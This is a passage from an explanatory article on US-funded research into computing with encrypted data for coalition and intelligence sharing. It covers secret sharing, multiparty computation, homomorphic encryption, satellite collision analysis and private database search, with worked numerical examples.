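# Government Research Programs on Computing with Encrypted Data for Coalition and Intelligence Sharing

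## The sharing problem and the methods offered for it

Computing with encrypted data is a family of mostly cryptographic methods for getting an answer from secret information without showing that information to whoever does the computing. The oldest date from around 1980. Since about 2010 the US government has paid researchers to turn these methods into working software, hoping that agencies and allied states could then pool what they know without handing it over. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography* identifies a need for them in intelligence sharing inside government, exchanges about cyber threats between government and industry, and coordination with coalition partners. A coalition here means a group of states or organisations that work together on a task but trust one another to differing degrees.

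The main programs belong to two agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the Pentagon's agency for ambitious, risky research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. *HECTOR Proposers' Day Brief* (Heiligman, 2017) counted the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI among IARPA's sixteen customers.

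### Two navies in the same waters

Two allied navies might each plan a submarine exercise in the same stretch of ocean in the same fortnight. Each wants to know whether its boats will get in the way of the other's, but neither will show its plan, because that would reveal where its boats go, how long they can stay there and what their commanders are practising for. If the sea is divided into numbered squares and the fortnight into days, each plan becomes a list of pairs, such as square 41 on Tuesday and square 42 on Wednesday. The navies then need to find out only whether the two lists have a pair in common.

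The problem would be easy if the parties had a custodian, a person or body they all trusted to hold their secrets and compute on them. Each navy would hand over its list, and the custodian would answer yes or no. But two states may have no such custodian, and one that held both plans would be a valuable target for spies.

A similar case occurred in February 2009, when HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, British and French submarines built to carry nuclear missiles, collided on patrol in the Atlantic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nuclear subs collided in Atlantic this month* (2009) reports that France at first said only that its boat had struck a submerged object, perhaps a shipping container. NATO allies tell one another roughly where their submerged submarines are under "waterspace management" agreements, but The National Interest's *NATO Nightmare* notes that these agreements exclude ballistic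 missile submarines. National Security Journal's commentary *Captain, We Hit Another Submarine* proposes that allies share short-lived "keep-out boxes" for such boats. This would probably help, but each box would still reveal roughly where a submarine planned to be.

Much naval planning does not require computing on encrypted data. For example, NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025) describes how officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom spent two weeks in San Diego with their American hosts, preparing for the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. Sharing is harder when partners need to coordinate but have reason to hide information from each other. *Ramifications of DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data Program* (2014), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists one such case among the possible uses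 of the technology. Allies fighting the same war would combine the most sensitive parts of their plans, without revealing them to each other, to find gaps in surveillance or risks of friendly fire.

### Why agencies withhold

Two kinds of label determine who may read a classified American document. The classification level depends on how much harm officials expect a leak to do to national security. They mark a document Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The releasability marking determines which foreigners may read the document. NOFORN bars all foreign nationals, while REL TO USA, GBR allows release to Britain. The two labels are independent, so a British officer with the right clearance may read a Secret document marked REL TO USA, GBR but not a Confidential one marked NOFORN.

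An executive order by President George W. Bush, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, presumed that any unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. The order that replaced it in 2009 kept this presumption, so an agency that receives an ally's report cannot simply pass it to a third country. In a coalition of five, each pair of members may share information that they cannot disclose to the other three.

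Rules explain only part of the reluctance to share. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Technologies for Controlled Information Sharing in Coalition Operations*, point out that coalition members range from close allies to adversaries and that their relations can change abruptly. Nobody can recall a document once a partner has it. The harm from a leak is also hard to estimate. RAND gives the example of an intercepted email which hints that the United States has not yet decided to reinforce a Marine unit in the Far East. An adversary might infer that plans for a command centre there are shaky, move its ships accordingly, and be better placed in a crisis. Each step is unlikely, but the loss could be enormous, and a cautious official who multiplies the probability by the loss will often keep the email secret.

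That official also takes the blame if something goes wrong, while others get most of the benefit of sharing. In *Post-Meeting Thoughts on Responsible Sharing of Federal Data*, Evans (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, was troubled by talk at a government roundtable that the main obstacle was chief information officers who would not sign off. Evans thought that releasing sensitive data should always require a difficult process, and that no technology should relieve the data's owners of responsibility for it.

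The usual technical answer is finer control over access to files. Defense One's *The military's zero-trust plans are about to face a big test* (2023) describes a network that US Indo-Pacific Command was building so that partners such as the Philippines and Taiwan could get the data they need without reaching unrelated classified files. This works when the useful information and the secret information are in different files, but for the two navies they are in the same file.

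### Adding secrets

*Secret sharing* splits a value into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing about the value until enough of them are combined to restore it. The simplest version requires all the shares and restores the value by adding them up.

Suppose three navies, A, B and C, want to know how many unidentified submarines they tracked last month in total without revealing their individual counts, which are 27, 45 and 16. They do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and know in advance that the total is below 100. Navy A draws two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 61 and 18, and picks a third so that all three add up to its count: 61 + 18 + 48 = 127, which is 27 modulo 100. It keeps the first of these shares, sends the second to B and sends the third to C. B and C split and distribute their own counts in the same way.

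| | Secret count | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 27 | 61 | 18 | 48 |
| From B | 45 | 9 | 70 | 66 |
| From C | 16 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 88 | 22 | 19 | 47 |

Each navy adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums, 22, 19 and 47, add up to 88, the true total.

Before the announcements, B has only one share of A's count, 18, which was equally likely whatever the count was. Even if B and C combine their shares, 18 and 48, they learn nothing about the count, because the missing share could still be anything from 0 to 99 and each possibility gives a different count. A faster computer could not break this secrecy, because it does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

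Once the shares are distributed, each navy adds the shares it holds without communicating with the others until it announces its result. Archer and Rohloff (2015), who built DARPA-funded prototypes described in *Computing with Data Privacy*, used the same arrangement with three servers in place of the navies.

### Multiplying secrets

*Secure multiparty computation* uses a protocol that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only its output. The function might be a total, an auction or, as in the navies' case, a comparison of two exercise plans. The navies' comparison is an example of private set intersection, which finds what two lists have in common. The protocol takes the place of the missing custodian, and cryptographers consider it secure if an attacker can do no more harm by attacking it than by taking part in a computation run by an incorruptible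 custodian. Protocols that can in theory handle any function have existed since the 1980s.

In practice some functions cost far more than others, and multiplication is the main reason. Suppose that, as one step in a longer calculation, the parties must multiply A's number of ships, 4, by the fuel each ship needs, 12 tonnes, which is B's secret. The owners split both numbers as before:

- ships: 61 + 18 + 25 = 104, which is 4 modulo 100
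- fuel: 9 + 70 + 33 = 112, which is 12 modulo 100

A holds 61 and 9, B holds 18 and 70, and C holds 25 and 33. If each party multiplies its own two shares, the results are 49, 60 and 25 modulo 100. These add up to 34, but the right answer is 48.

The result is wrong because the product (61 + 18 + 25) × (9 + 70 + 33) expands to nine terms, and the parties have computed only three of them. Each of the other six, such as 18 × 33, is one party's share multiplied by another's. No party can compute these terms alone, so the parties have to exchange messages.

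To solve this, each server in Archer and Rohloff's system passed its shares to a neighbour. Each server then held two of the three shares of each value, which still reveal nothing about it, and together the three servers could compute all nine terms.

| Party | Own shares | Shares received | Products it adds up | Result modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 and 9 | 18 and 70 | 61×9 + 61×70 + 18×9 | 81 |
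| B | 18 and 70 | 25 and 33 | 18×70 + 18×33 + 25×70 | 4 |
| C | 25 and 33 | 61 and 9 | 25×33 + 25×9 + 61×33 | 63 |

The results add up to 148, or 48 modulo 100. (The table leaves out one precaution. Before sending anything, the servers refresh their shares with new random numbers that cancel out in the total. Otherwise a server might collect all three shares of some value over a run of multiplications.)

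One such exchange takes little time. But a program that compares two numbers or searches a text has to break the task into many multiplications, and often one cannot start until another has finished. RAND wrote in 2014 that 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of messages were typical, though many useful protocols needed far fewer. If a message takes a twentieth of a second to cross an ocean and come back, 10,000 rounds mean more than eight minutes of waiting, however fast the computers are.

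### Other ways to hide the data

*Homomorphic encryption* avoids the back-and-forth by letting someone without the key compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result. "Fully" homomorphic means that any computation is possible. One navy could send its encrypted plan to the other, which would compare it with its own plan without being able to read it, then return an encrypted yes or no. This requires heavy computation, partly because every operation adds some noise to the encrypted data and too much noise makes the result unreadable. If five states encrypt their data under one key, whoever holds that key can read everything. A newer variant therefore splits the key among the parties by secret sharing, so that they can decrypt only together. It is not yet a standard, but NIST, the US standards agency, heard talks on planned submissions of such schemes at a workshop in January 2026.

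A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. David Archer of the research company Galois, speaking to Federal Computer Week (2019), compared it to "wrapping a black box around the data". The parties send their data to the enclave, which computes on it at close to ordinary speed. In effect, the chip becomes their shared custodian. Evans lists what they must then trust: the chip's design, the factory that made it, whoever generates and manages its keys, the physical security of the building and all the software inside the enclave. Publishing the design lets outsiders check it, but the parties must still take the rest on trust. That may be acceptable to two companies in one country, but two states would first have to agree on whose factory should make the chip.

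*Differential privacy* protects the people or events behind a published statistic by adding measured random noise. Myers and colleagues give the example of an epidemiologist who is allowed to see the number of infected people in a community, along with birth dates and genders but no names. If someone adds a new record and the number of infected goes up by one, the epidemiologist knows that the new person is infected. The epidemiologist can probably also work out who it is, since birth date, gender and postcode identify a person in about 85 percent of cases. With noise in both counts, the difference between them no longer reveals that the new person is infected.

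The formal definition considers two databases, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and a noisy procedure M that answers questions about them. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person's data can make any answer at most about a tenth more likely. A smaller ε gives better protection but a less accurate statistic.

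### What kind of cheat to expect

Any claim that a protocol is secure depends on assumptions about the participants. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A *malicious* party may also break the protocol. The protocol that A, B and C used to compute their sum is secure against a semi-honest party but not a malicious one. If B announces 29 instead of 19, the total becomes 98, and neither A nor C can detect the error.

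Some protocols protect against malicious parties by attaching a check value to each share to expose tampering, or by requiring each party to give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the protocol and reveals nothing else. Both methods add computation and messages. Archer and Rohloff's prototypes used neither and assumed semi-honest servers.

Evans holds that using a semi-honest protocol as it stands "never makes sense in practice". This is surely right for rival states, but it seems too strong for two agencies of one government that run the same audited software and mainly fear a careless employee or a later break-in at one of them. In that case, a semi-honest protocol keeps the other agency's data off the machine that leaks.

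Designers must also decide how many colluding parties a protocol should withstand. *Multiparty Computation* (Fehr, 2019), a lecture in honour of the cryptographer David Chaum, quotes an early description of a protocol for use between countries. Under that protocol, some countries can learn the others' secrets only if a majority of all the countries conspires and also breaks the encryption.

### Two limits that no protocol removes

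A protocol does the work of an honest custodian, so it has the same limits. If one of the navies submits a false list, neither a custodian nor the protocol can detect it. Security against malicious parties does not help, because a party can carry out every step correctly on invented data.

The data that parties submit can sometimes be checked against outside evidence. RAND discusses satellite operators who want to know whether their satellites might collide without revealing the exact orbits. A protocol could reject any orbit that contradicts telescope observations. Parties can also agree to accept only figures signed by an inspector, but they must then trust the inspector. An exercise plan allows no such check because it describes what a navy intends to do, which nobody can observe.

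The other limit is that the output can reveal private data even if the protocol hides everything else. When the navies announced a total of 88, A could subtract its own 27 and learn that B and C had tracked 61 submarines between them. If A and B shared their counts with each other, they could work out C's exactly. If the parties had published the 48 tonnes of fuel, B could have divided by 12 to find out how many ships A has. Cryptographers use the term leakage for what a party can infer about secret data from the output, the access pattern or the timing of a computation. *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Scheduling for Coalition Operations*, a paper on scheduling aid deliveries by several nations, notes that "information about private data can leak" even with multiparty computation. Evans argues that any useful output must reveal something about the data.

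The two limits are worst in combination. RAND illustrates this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. One knows that the other has between $6 million and $10 million, and enters $8 million regardless of their own real fortune. The answer cuts the range in half, and eleven more rounds would narrow it to within a thousand dollars. A navy could do the same by submitting a "plan" covering one square on one day, then another, until it had mapped its partner's entire exercise.

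The parties can guard against this by limiting how many questions anyone may ask, or by making the answers coarser. They can also add noise, as differential privacy does, which works well for totals and averages. But the two navies want to know whether their submarines might collide, and an answer that is wrong at random is of little use to them.

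## PROCEED and the first attempts to make encrypted computation usable, 2010 to 2015

For decades cryptographers did not know whether fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data, was possible. Craig Gentry, a researcher at IBM, devised the first such scheme in 2009, but it was far too slow to use. DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data (PROCEED) program aimed to make fully homomorphic encryption faster, and also funded work on secure multiparty computation and secret sharing.

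### How Gentry's scheme computes on hidden bits

Gentry built the scheme from geometric objects called ideal lattices. He soon helped design a simpler version that uses whole numbers and works on the same principle.

The secret key is an odd number, say 1001. To encrypt a bit, 0 or 1, the owner adds a small random even number and a large random multiple of the key. An encrypted 1 might be 1 + 6 + 52 × 1001 = 52,059. To decrypt it, the owner divides by 1001. The remainder is 7, which is odd, so the bit was 1. An even remainder would have meant 0.

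This small remainder is the noise. Without the random even number, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and anyone who had two or three of them could find the key by working out their greatest common divisor. (Real schemes also use vastly larger numbers, so that nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.)

Suppose a server without the key also holds a second encrypted 1, namely 1 + 10 + 38 × 1001 = 38,049, with a remainder of 11. The server can add or multiply the two encrypted numbers:

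- The sum is 90,108. Dividing by 1001 leaves 18, which is even, so the owner reads 0.
- The product is 1,980,792,891. Dividing by 1001 leaves 77, which is odd, so the owner reads 1.

Adding two bits gives 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, while multiplying them gives 1 only when both are 1. Any computer program can be broken down into these two operations.

The noise grows with each operation. Adding the two encrypted numbers gave a remainder of 7 + 11 = 18, and multiplying them gave 7 × 11 = 77. If the server multiplies that product by a third encrypted 1, whose remainder is 15, the noise becomes 1155. This is larger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves 154 instead of 1155. Because 154 is even, the owner reads the result as 0, although 1 × 1 × 1 is 1.

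A longer key delays the failure only briefly, because the number of digits in the noise roughly doubles each time the server multiplies two numbers that are themselves products. Ten such steps turn two-digit noise into noise of about 2,000 digits, and twenty produce about two million.

### Bootstrapping

The data's owner can remove the noise by decrypting a bit and encrypting it again. The server cannot do this because it has no key. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, lets the server carry out the decryption without seeing the result.

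The owner first encrypts the secret key, bit by bit, and gives the encrypted bits to the server. Decryption is itself a calculation that takes a key and an encrypted number and returns a bit, so the server can run it on encrypted data, using the encrypted key and the noisy number as inputs. The result is the same bit, still encrypted. Decryption removes the old noise, so the new number carries only the noise that the calculation added.

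This works only if decryption is simple enough that the noise it adds leaves room for at least one more multiplication. In the basic scheme it was too complicated. Gentry simplified it by publishing a long list of numbers containing a small, secret subset whose sum could serve as the key, so that decrypting consisted mostly of adding up the right few numbers. The scheme's security then depended on two further assumptions, that nobody could identify the subset and that an owner could safely hand out a key encrypted under itself.

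Computing on encrypted data is slow for several reasons, and their effects multiply. A single encrypted bit can be a number hundreds of thousands of digits long, and each logical operation means adding or multiplying such numbers. The server must also refresh its results repeatedly, and each refresh takes thousands more of these operations. With unencrypted data, an ordinary processor handles dozens of bits in one step and takes billions of steps a second.

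John Launchbury, who directed the DARPA office responsible for PROCEED, said in AFCEA's *When Confidentiality and Security Collide* that the combined effect made protected computation about 100 trillion times slower than the same computation on unprotected data, with each logical operation taking two seconds.

### What PROCEED aimed for and what it reached

Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions* says DARPA first instructed its teams of cryptographers in 2010, while *Maturity and Performance of Programmable Secure Computation* dates the PROCEED program from 2011 to 2015. DARPA's own summary, *PROCEED*, begins with cloud computing, where clients would have a company's servers run programs on their encrypted data.

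Making encrypted computation practical required better programming tools and hardware as well as better cryptography. Galois' *PROCEED* describes how the company coordinated the research and worked with groups designing programming languages, libraries of ready-made operations and methods for using programmable hardware. New languages were necessary because ordinary programs constantly make decisions based on their data. A server that cannot read a number cannot tell whether it exceeds 100, so it cannot use that test to choose between two operations. It has to do both and combine the results. If b is an encrypted bit that records the outcome of the test, and x and y are the two results, the server computes b × x + (1 − b) × y, which equals x when b is 1 and y when b is 0. The server also cannot tell when a loop that depends on encrypted data should stop, so it must run the loop for as long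 as the longest case could need.

Researchers commonly compared methods by timing them on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most web traffic. One party might supply the key and another the message, and the protocol would encrypt the message without either party learning the other's input. AES suits this purpose because it is precisely standardized and requires several thousand multiplications of bits, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

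The sources give different figures for the starting speed of fully homomorphic encryption and for the target speed. The table converts them into time per logical operation, using Launchbury's figure of two seconds per operation for a 100-trillion-fold slowdown. This implies an ordinary machine that does 50 trillion logical operations a second, so the times are averages over many bits processed together. The last column shows how long a job would take on encrypted data if an unprotected computer could do it in one second.

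| | Slowdown | Time per logical operation | Time for a one-second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry's first scheme, in both RAND and AFCEA | 100 trillion | 2 seconds | 3 million years |
| Starting point given by DARPA | nearly 10 billion | 0.2 milliseconds | 300 years |
| Target given by Launchbury in AFCEA | 1 billion | 20 microseconds | 32 years |
| Result given by Launchbury in AFCEA | 100 million | 2 microseconds | 3 years |
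| Target given by RAND | 10 million | 0.2 microseconds | 4 months |

The program beat its target by a factor of ten by Launchbury's account, but missed it by the same factor by RAND's. RAND's figure is probably the better guide to what DARPA hoped for in 2014. RAND wrote that year, before the program ended, while Launchbury spoke after the result was known. DARPA also paid for RAND's study, and the study's DARPA sponsor had explained the subject to its researchers. The two figures may, however, refer to different stages or tests.

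PROCEED made the method a million times faster if measured from Gentry's first scheme, but about a hundred times faster if measured from the figure on DARPA's page. DARPA's figure may refer to a later version, since cryptographers were improving on Gentry's scheme almost as soon as it appeared.

Even at the best of these figures, the method was too slow for most work. Launchbury compared a billionfold slowdown to the speed difference between a supercomputer and a handheld device, and thought that with a slowdown of 100 million one "could imagine using it" for a specialised need. RAND expected many decisions about adoption to be close calls even if the program met its goals. DARPA later paid for special chips to reduce the slowdown further.

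Secure multiparty computation was initially much faster than homomorphic encryption, with DARPA estimating that it typically slowed computation by a factor of 100 or more. RAND points out that homomorphic encryption may still be the better choice over a slow connection because it avoids the repeated exchange of messages.

### The satellite problem

In February 2009, the American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251. Suh, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* that the collision produced more than 1,800 pieces of debris at least 10 centimetres across, many of which will stay in orbit until the end of the century. According to *Scientific American*, ground tracking had suggested that the satellites would miss each other, but data from instruments on board even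 one of them would have contradicted that prediction.

Satellite operators keep precise orbital data to themselves. Governments fear that an enemy could use it to aim anti-satellite weapons, and companies fear that rivals could work out what a satellite can do, whether it still works and how long it will last. Some large operators had begun giving their data to a company that acted as custodian, but every new participant had to trust that same company.

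The case therefore resembled that of the two navies, and it became PROCEED's best-known application. In 2014 RAND's *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing* examined whether multiparty computation could handle it. (Satellite operators call a close approach a "conjunction".) The study estimated running times by counting the operations in a standard method for calculating the risk of collision. Other researchers had meanwhile begun to build an actual system.

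### Calculating the probability

Each operator enters its satellite's radius, its position and velocity at the moment of closest approach, and the uncertainty in that position. The uncertainty is a covariance matrix, a table that gives the likely size of the error in each direction and how strongly errors in different directions are correlated.

The usual calculation, as described by Suh and colleagues, treats the satellites as spheres and assumes the encounter is so brief that both fly in straight lines. It has four steps.

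1. Subtract one position from the other, and one velocity from the other, to find how the satellites move relative to each other.
2. Add the two covariance matrices to obtain the combined uncertainty, and add the two radii to obtain R, the distance at which the satellites touch.
3. Look at the encounter along the direction of relative motion, which reduces three dimensions to a flat plane. Each point in the plane stands for a possible error in the predicted distance between the satellites, and small errors are more likely than large ones. The errors that would cause a collision form a disc of radius R.
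4. Add up the probability of all the errors inside the disc.

In symbols, the probability is

P = 1 / (2π√|C|) × ∬ exp(−½ uᵀC⁻¹u) du,

where C is the combined covariance matrix in the plane, |C| is its determinant, u is a point in the plane, and the double integral covers the disc, whose centre lies at the predicted miss.

If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with a standard deviation of σ, and R is much smaller than σ, the formula simplifies to

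P ≈ R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance by which the satellites are predicted to miss each other.

If two satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres are heading straight for each other, d is zero. The calculated probability of a collision is about 12 percent if σ is 10 metres, but only 1 in 80,000 if σ is a kilometre, in which case neither operator is likely to do anything. Rough data can make a real collision course look safe, which is why the operators' own precise measurements are so valuable.

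### Why the arithmetic is hard to protect

A satellite in low orbit is about 7,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, but the answer depends on differences of a few metres. Subtracting one position from the other cancels most of the leading digits, so the remaining digits must be accurate. The exponential then varies by many orders of magnitude. With a σ of 100 metres, its value is about 0.14 for a miss of 200 metres and about 2 × 10⁻²² for a miss of a kilometre.

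Ordinary computers represent numbers of very different sizes in floating point, which stores the significant digits separately from an exponent that gives the scale, as in 7.1 × 10⁶. The protocols of the time mostly handled whole numbers or single bits. Researchers could share the digits and the exponent as separate secrets, but they then lost the main advantage of secret sharing, which is that parties can add numbers without exchanging messages. Adding 7.1 × 10⁶ and 3.4 × 10² requires first shifting the digits of the second number four places to the right. When the inputs are secret, no party may know which number is larger or how far to shift. The parties must compare the exponents and perform the shift under the protocol, so every addition requires messages.

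The formula also needs division, square roots and exponentials, each of which the parties must build from many additions and multiplications. A computer can only approximate the double integral. It can cut the disc into thin strips, use a standard function called the error function to find the probability for each strip, and add up the results.

### Three servers or two operators

Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, programmed floating-point addition and multiplication on Sharemind, a system from the Estonian company Cybernetica. They then programmed the inverse, the square root, the exponential and the error function, and finally the whole collision calculation, which they judged feasible. According to Cybernetica's *a safer space*, the prototype of a collision avoidance tool made under PROCEED dates from 2015.

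Sharemind splits each input among three servers, much as the three navies split their counts. This makes multiplication fairly efficient, but the operators have to find three hosts that will not collude. Two companies could probably agree on hosts, but Russia and the United States would have much the same difficulty as in choosing a custodian, even though each host would know less than a custodian would.

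*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which the two operators compute directly with each other, without outside servers, and neither needs to trust anyone else. The protocol combines two techniques from the 1980s.

The first is the Goldreich-Micali-Wigderson protocol, in which each party holds one share of every value. As with the navies, multiplication requires terms that mix one party's share with the other's. Two parties can compute such a term by *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one without the sender learning which.

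Suppose operator A holds 18, operator B holds a secret bit, and they want shares of the product modulo 100. A picks a random number, say 40, and offers two numbers, 40 for a bit of 0 and 58 for a bit of 1. B takes the one that matches its bit, and A keeps −40, which is 60 modulo 100. If B's bit is 1, the shares are 58 and 60, which add up to 18. If it is 0, they are 40 and 60, which add up to 0. Neither operator has learned the other's number. They can multiply by a longer number one binary digit at a time.

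The second technique is the garbled circuit. One party writes the calculation as small tables, one for each logical operation, and encrypts them. The other party works through the tables with keys that open only the entries for the actual inputs, without learning what the entries mean. The parties send a lot of data, but the number of exchanges does not grow with the length of the calculation.

Hemenway and colleagues proved their protocol secure against a semi-honest operator and showed how to add check values to protect against a malicious one. For satellites, this second protection may matter more than secrecy. Learning a rival's orbit gives an operator an advantage, but an operator who changes the result from "collision likely" to "collision unlikely" could cause both sides not to move their satellites out of the way.

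### How long it took

Hemenway and colleagues reported that the calculation took "only a few minutes" on an ordinary laptop. Scientific American gives 90 seconds on standard hardware, compared with milliseconds for the unprotected version. That is roughly 10,000 to 90,000 times slower, far more than the minimum hundredfold slowdown that DARPA gave for multiparty computation in general. Floating-point arithmetic is probably a large part of the reason. Fully homomorphic encryption would still have been much slower. At the 100-million-fold slowdown that PROCEED reached, a one-millisecond calculation would take 28 hours.

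Two operators who already know that their satellites will pass close to each other can wait 90 seconds for the protocol to run, since they usually have days to decide what to do. But 90 seconds per pair is too slow for checking every satellite against every other. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) quotes European Space Agency figures of about 17,610 satellites now in space. They form 155 million pairs, and a single machine that spent 90 seconds on each would need more than 400 years. Operators would have to use rough public data to pick out the close approaches and run the protocol only on those. When PROCEED was ending, however, Scientific American reported that nobody was using the protocols in practice.

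Finding the moment of closest approach is another calculation on secret data. Operators record a satellite's position at intervals, often of a minute, and have to estimate where it is in between. Valdma and Veskus (2025), in *Decade of Advancement*, describe ShareSat as a project that extended the 2015 Sharemind prototype with European Space Agency funding. ShareSat at first drew a straight line between neighbouring points. Varkel tested this on real orbits by deleting a point and estimating it from its neighbours, a minute away on each side. The straight line was wrong by 15 kilometres on average. This error grows with the square of the gap, so it would still be nearly 4 kilometres for points one minute apart instead of two. A curve through six points reduced the average error to 3 centimetres, well within the required metre, but it required more multiplications and divisions under the protocol.

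*Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (2025) returns to homomorphic encryption and examines whether CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, is precise and fast enough. Homomorphic encryption directly supports only addition and multiplication, which makes it poorly suited to computing the integral, so Suh and colleagues avoid it. Their protocol instead draws random points from the combined uncertainty and counts how many fall in the collision disc. This is simpler, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of points. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take roughly a million points.

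### Which inputs are worth hiding

All these protocols hide the satellites' positions as well as the uncertainties. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues objected in *The Final Security Frontier* (2026) that hiding positions wastes effort, because ground stations can measure a satellite's position and velocity anyway. They argued that the covariance matrices need protection instead, because outsiders cannot measure them accurately and they reveal how good a satellite's sensors are.

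The group tested a two-party protocol for satellites that fly within 500 kilometres of each other and must avoid collisions without help from the ground. Assuming a semi-honest partner, the protocol ran in 7.38 seconds on a small radiation-tolerant computer. This time is not directly comparable with the 90-second result because the protocol calculates how the satellites should steer rather than the probability that they will collide.

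Their objection is persuasive for a satellite that stays on a steady course and is tracked well. It is weaker for one that is about to manoeuvre, because telescopes cannot observe a future course, and the group accepts that some owners want to hide future positions. The 2009 collision also shows that ground tracking was not always good enough, which is part of why operators needed a protocol.

### What a high probability gives away

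ShareSat outputs the identities of the two satellites, the probability of a collision and the estimated time of closest approach. An operator who receives a high probability learns roughly where the other satellite will be at that time, because it will be near the operator's own.

The simplified formula shows how precisely. For a given miss distance d, the probability is highest when σ is d/√2, and it then equals R²/(e × d²), where e is about 2.718. No amount of uncertainty can push it higher. With a combined radius of 5 metres, a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore means that the predicted miss is less than 100 metres. A probability of 1 in 10,000, at which operators commonly consider moving a satellite, means that it is less than about 300 metres. (These limits assume that the uncertainty is equal in all directions. If it is long and thin, the miss can be larger.)

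An operator whose satellite had two close approaches with the same secret satellite could work out most of its path, because two such positions and the time between them very nearly determine an orbit, though one position alone does not. A low probability reveals much less, since it mostly rules out one small region of space at one moment.

An exact probability can also expose the covariance matrix that Brandon and colleagues want to protect. An operator could enter a true orbit with an invented uncertainty, then repeat the calculation with other invented values. Each result gives the operator an equation containing the other side's secrets. The plane of the encounter has only five unknowns, two for the miss and three for the uncertainty, so a handful of runs could be enough to solve for them. RAND suggested checking orbits against telescope observations as a defence against false inputs,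 but this would not help here because the orbit is genuine.

The operators could make this much harder by allowing only one run per encounter and having the protocol reveal only whether the probability exceeds an agreed threshold. A "yes" would still place the other satellite within a few hundred metres. The operators would then have to agree on which satellite should move, and anyone with a good telescope could observe the manoeuvre.

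## Searching a database without revealing the question, 2011 onward

The navies and the satellite operators each contributed the same kind of data, but in a database search one side holds all the data and the other has only a question. RAND left plain text search out of its list of uses for PROCEED because other algorithms could do it far more efficiently. IARPA paid for much of the work on those algorithms, which came much closer to the speed of ordinary software than PROCEED's methods did.

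### The watch list

An analyst on a classified network may need a record from a database that another agency, an ally or a company keeps on a less secure one. Searching that database for a name shows its owner whom the analyst is interested in. The analyst's agency could instead copy the whole database onto its own network, but it would then hold records on many people who have nothing to do with the search. IARPA's Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) program took up this problem, which an IARPA poster of the same name calls a Gordian knot.

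The airline watch list is a familiar case. According to RAND, the US government at first gave airlines the list and left them to check it against their reservations. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, worried that airline employees would leak the names to terrorists, so it set up Secure Flight, in which the airlines sent their passenger lists to the TSA. Civil liberties groups then objected that the government could see everyone's travel details. Each side had a good reason not to hand over its list, and they only needed to know which names were on both.

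### Private information retrieval

*Private information retrieval* lets someone fetch a record from a database without its owner learning which record. Homomorphic encryption is one way to do this.

Suppose an airline holds four records, each a single digit: 7, 3, 9 and 4. The TSA wants the third, so it writes a selector for each record: 1 for the third and 0 for the others. It encrypts the selectors with the whole-number scheme that Gentry helped design, again using 1001 as the key. The only change is that the noise is a multiple of 10 instead of 2, so the message can be any digit. The airline multiplies each record by its encrypted selector.

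| Record | Selector | Encrypted selector | Record × encrypted selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 10 + 52 × 1001 = 52,062 | 364,434 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 + 38 × 1001 = 38,058 | 114,174 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 + 71 × 1001 = 71,082 | 639,738 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 + 25 × 1001 = 25,055 | 100,220 |

The airline adds up the last column and returns the total, 1,218,566. The TSA divides by 1001, gets a remainder of 349, and reads off the last digit, 9. The airline cannot tell which selector was the 1.

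The airline has to include every record in the calculation, because it could skip one only if it knew the TSA did not want it. A question to a database of 100 million records therefore takes at least 100 million multiplications. The airline still learns when the TSA asks and how often.

Private information retrieval would satisfy the TSA by hiding its question, but not the civil liberties groups, because it does little to protect the data. The TSA can fetch any passenger's record, whether or not the person is on the watch list. In this small example, the TSA even learns something about the records it did not ask for. Because it chose the noise, it knows that 349 is 10 times the first record plus 20 times the second, 11 times the third and 30 times the fourth.

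### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection*, the kind of comparison the two navies needed, protects both lists. It can reveal either the items that appear on both lists or only how many there are.

Each side has to add a secret of its own when it scrambles the names to be compared. If both sides used only the same public scrambling function, an airline could scramble every name in a telephone directory and see which results appeared on the TSA's list. There are few enough names to make this practical.

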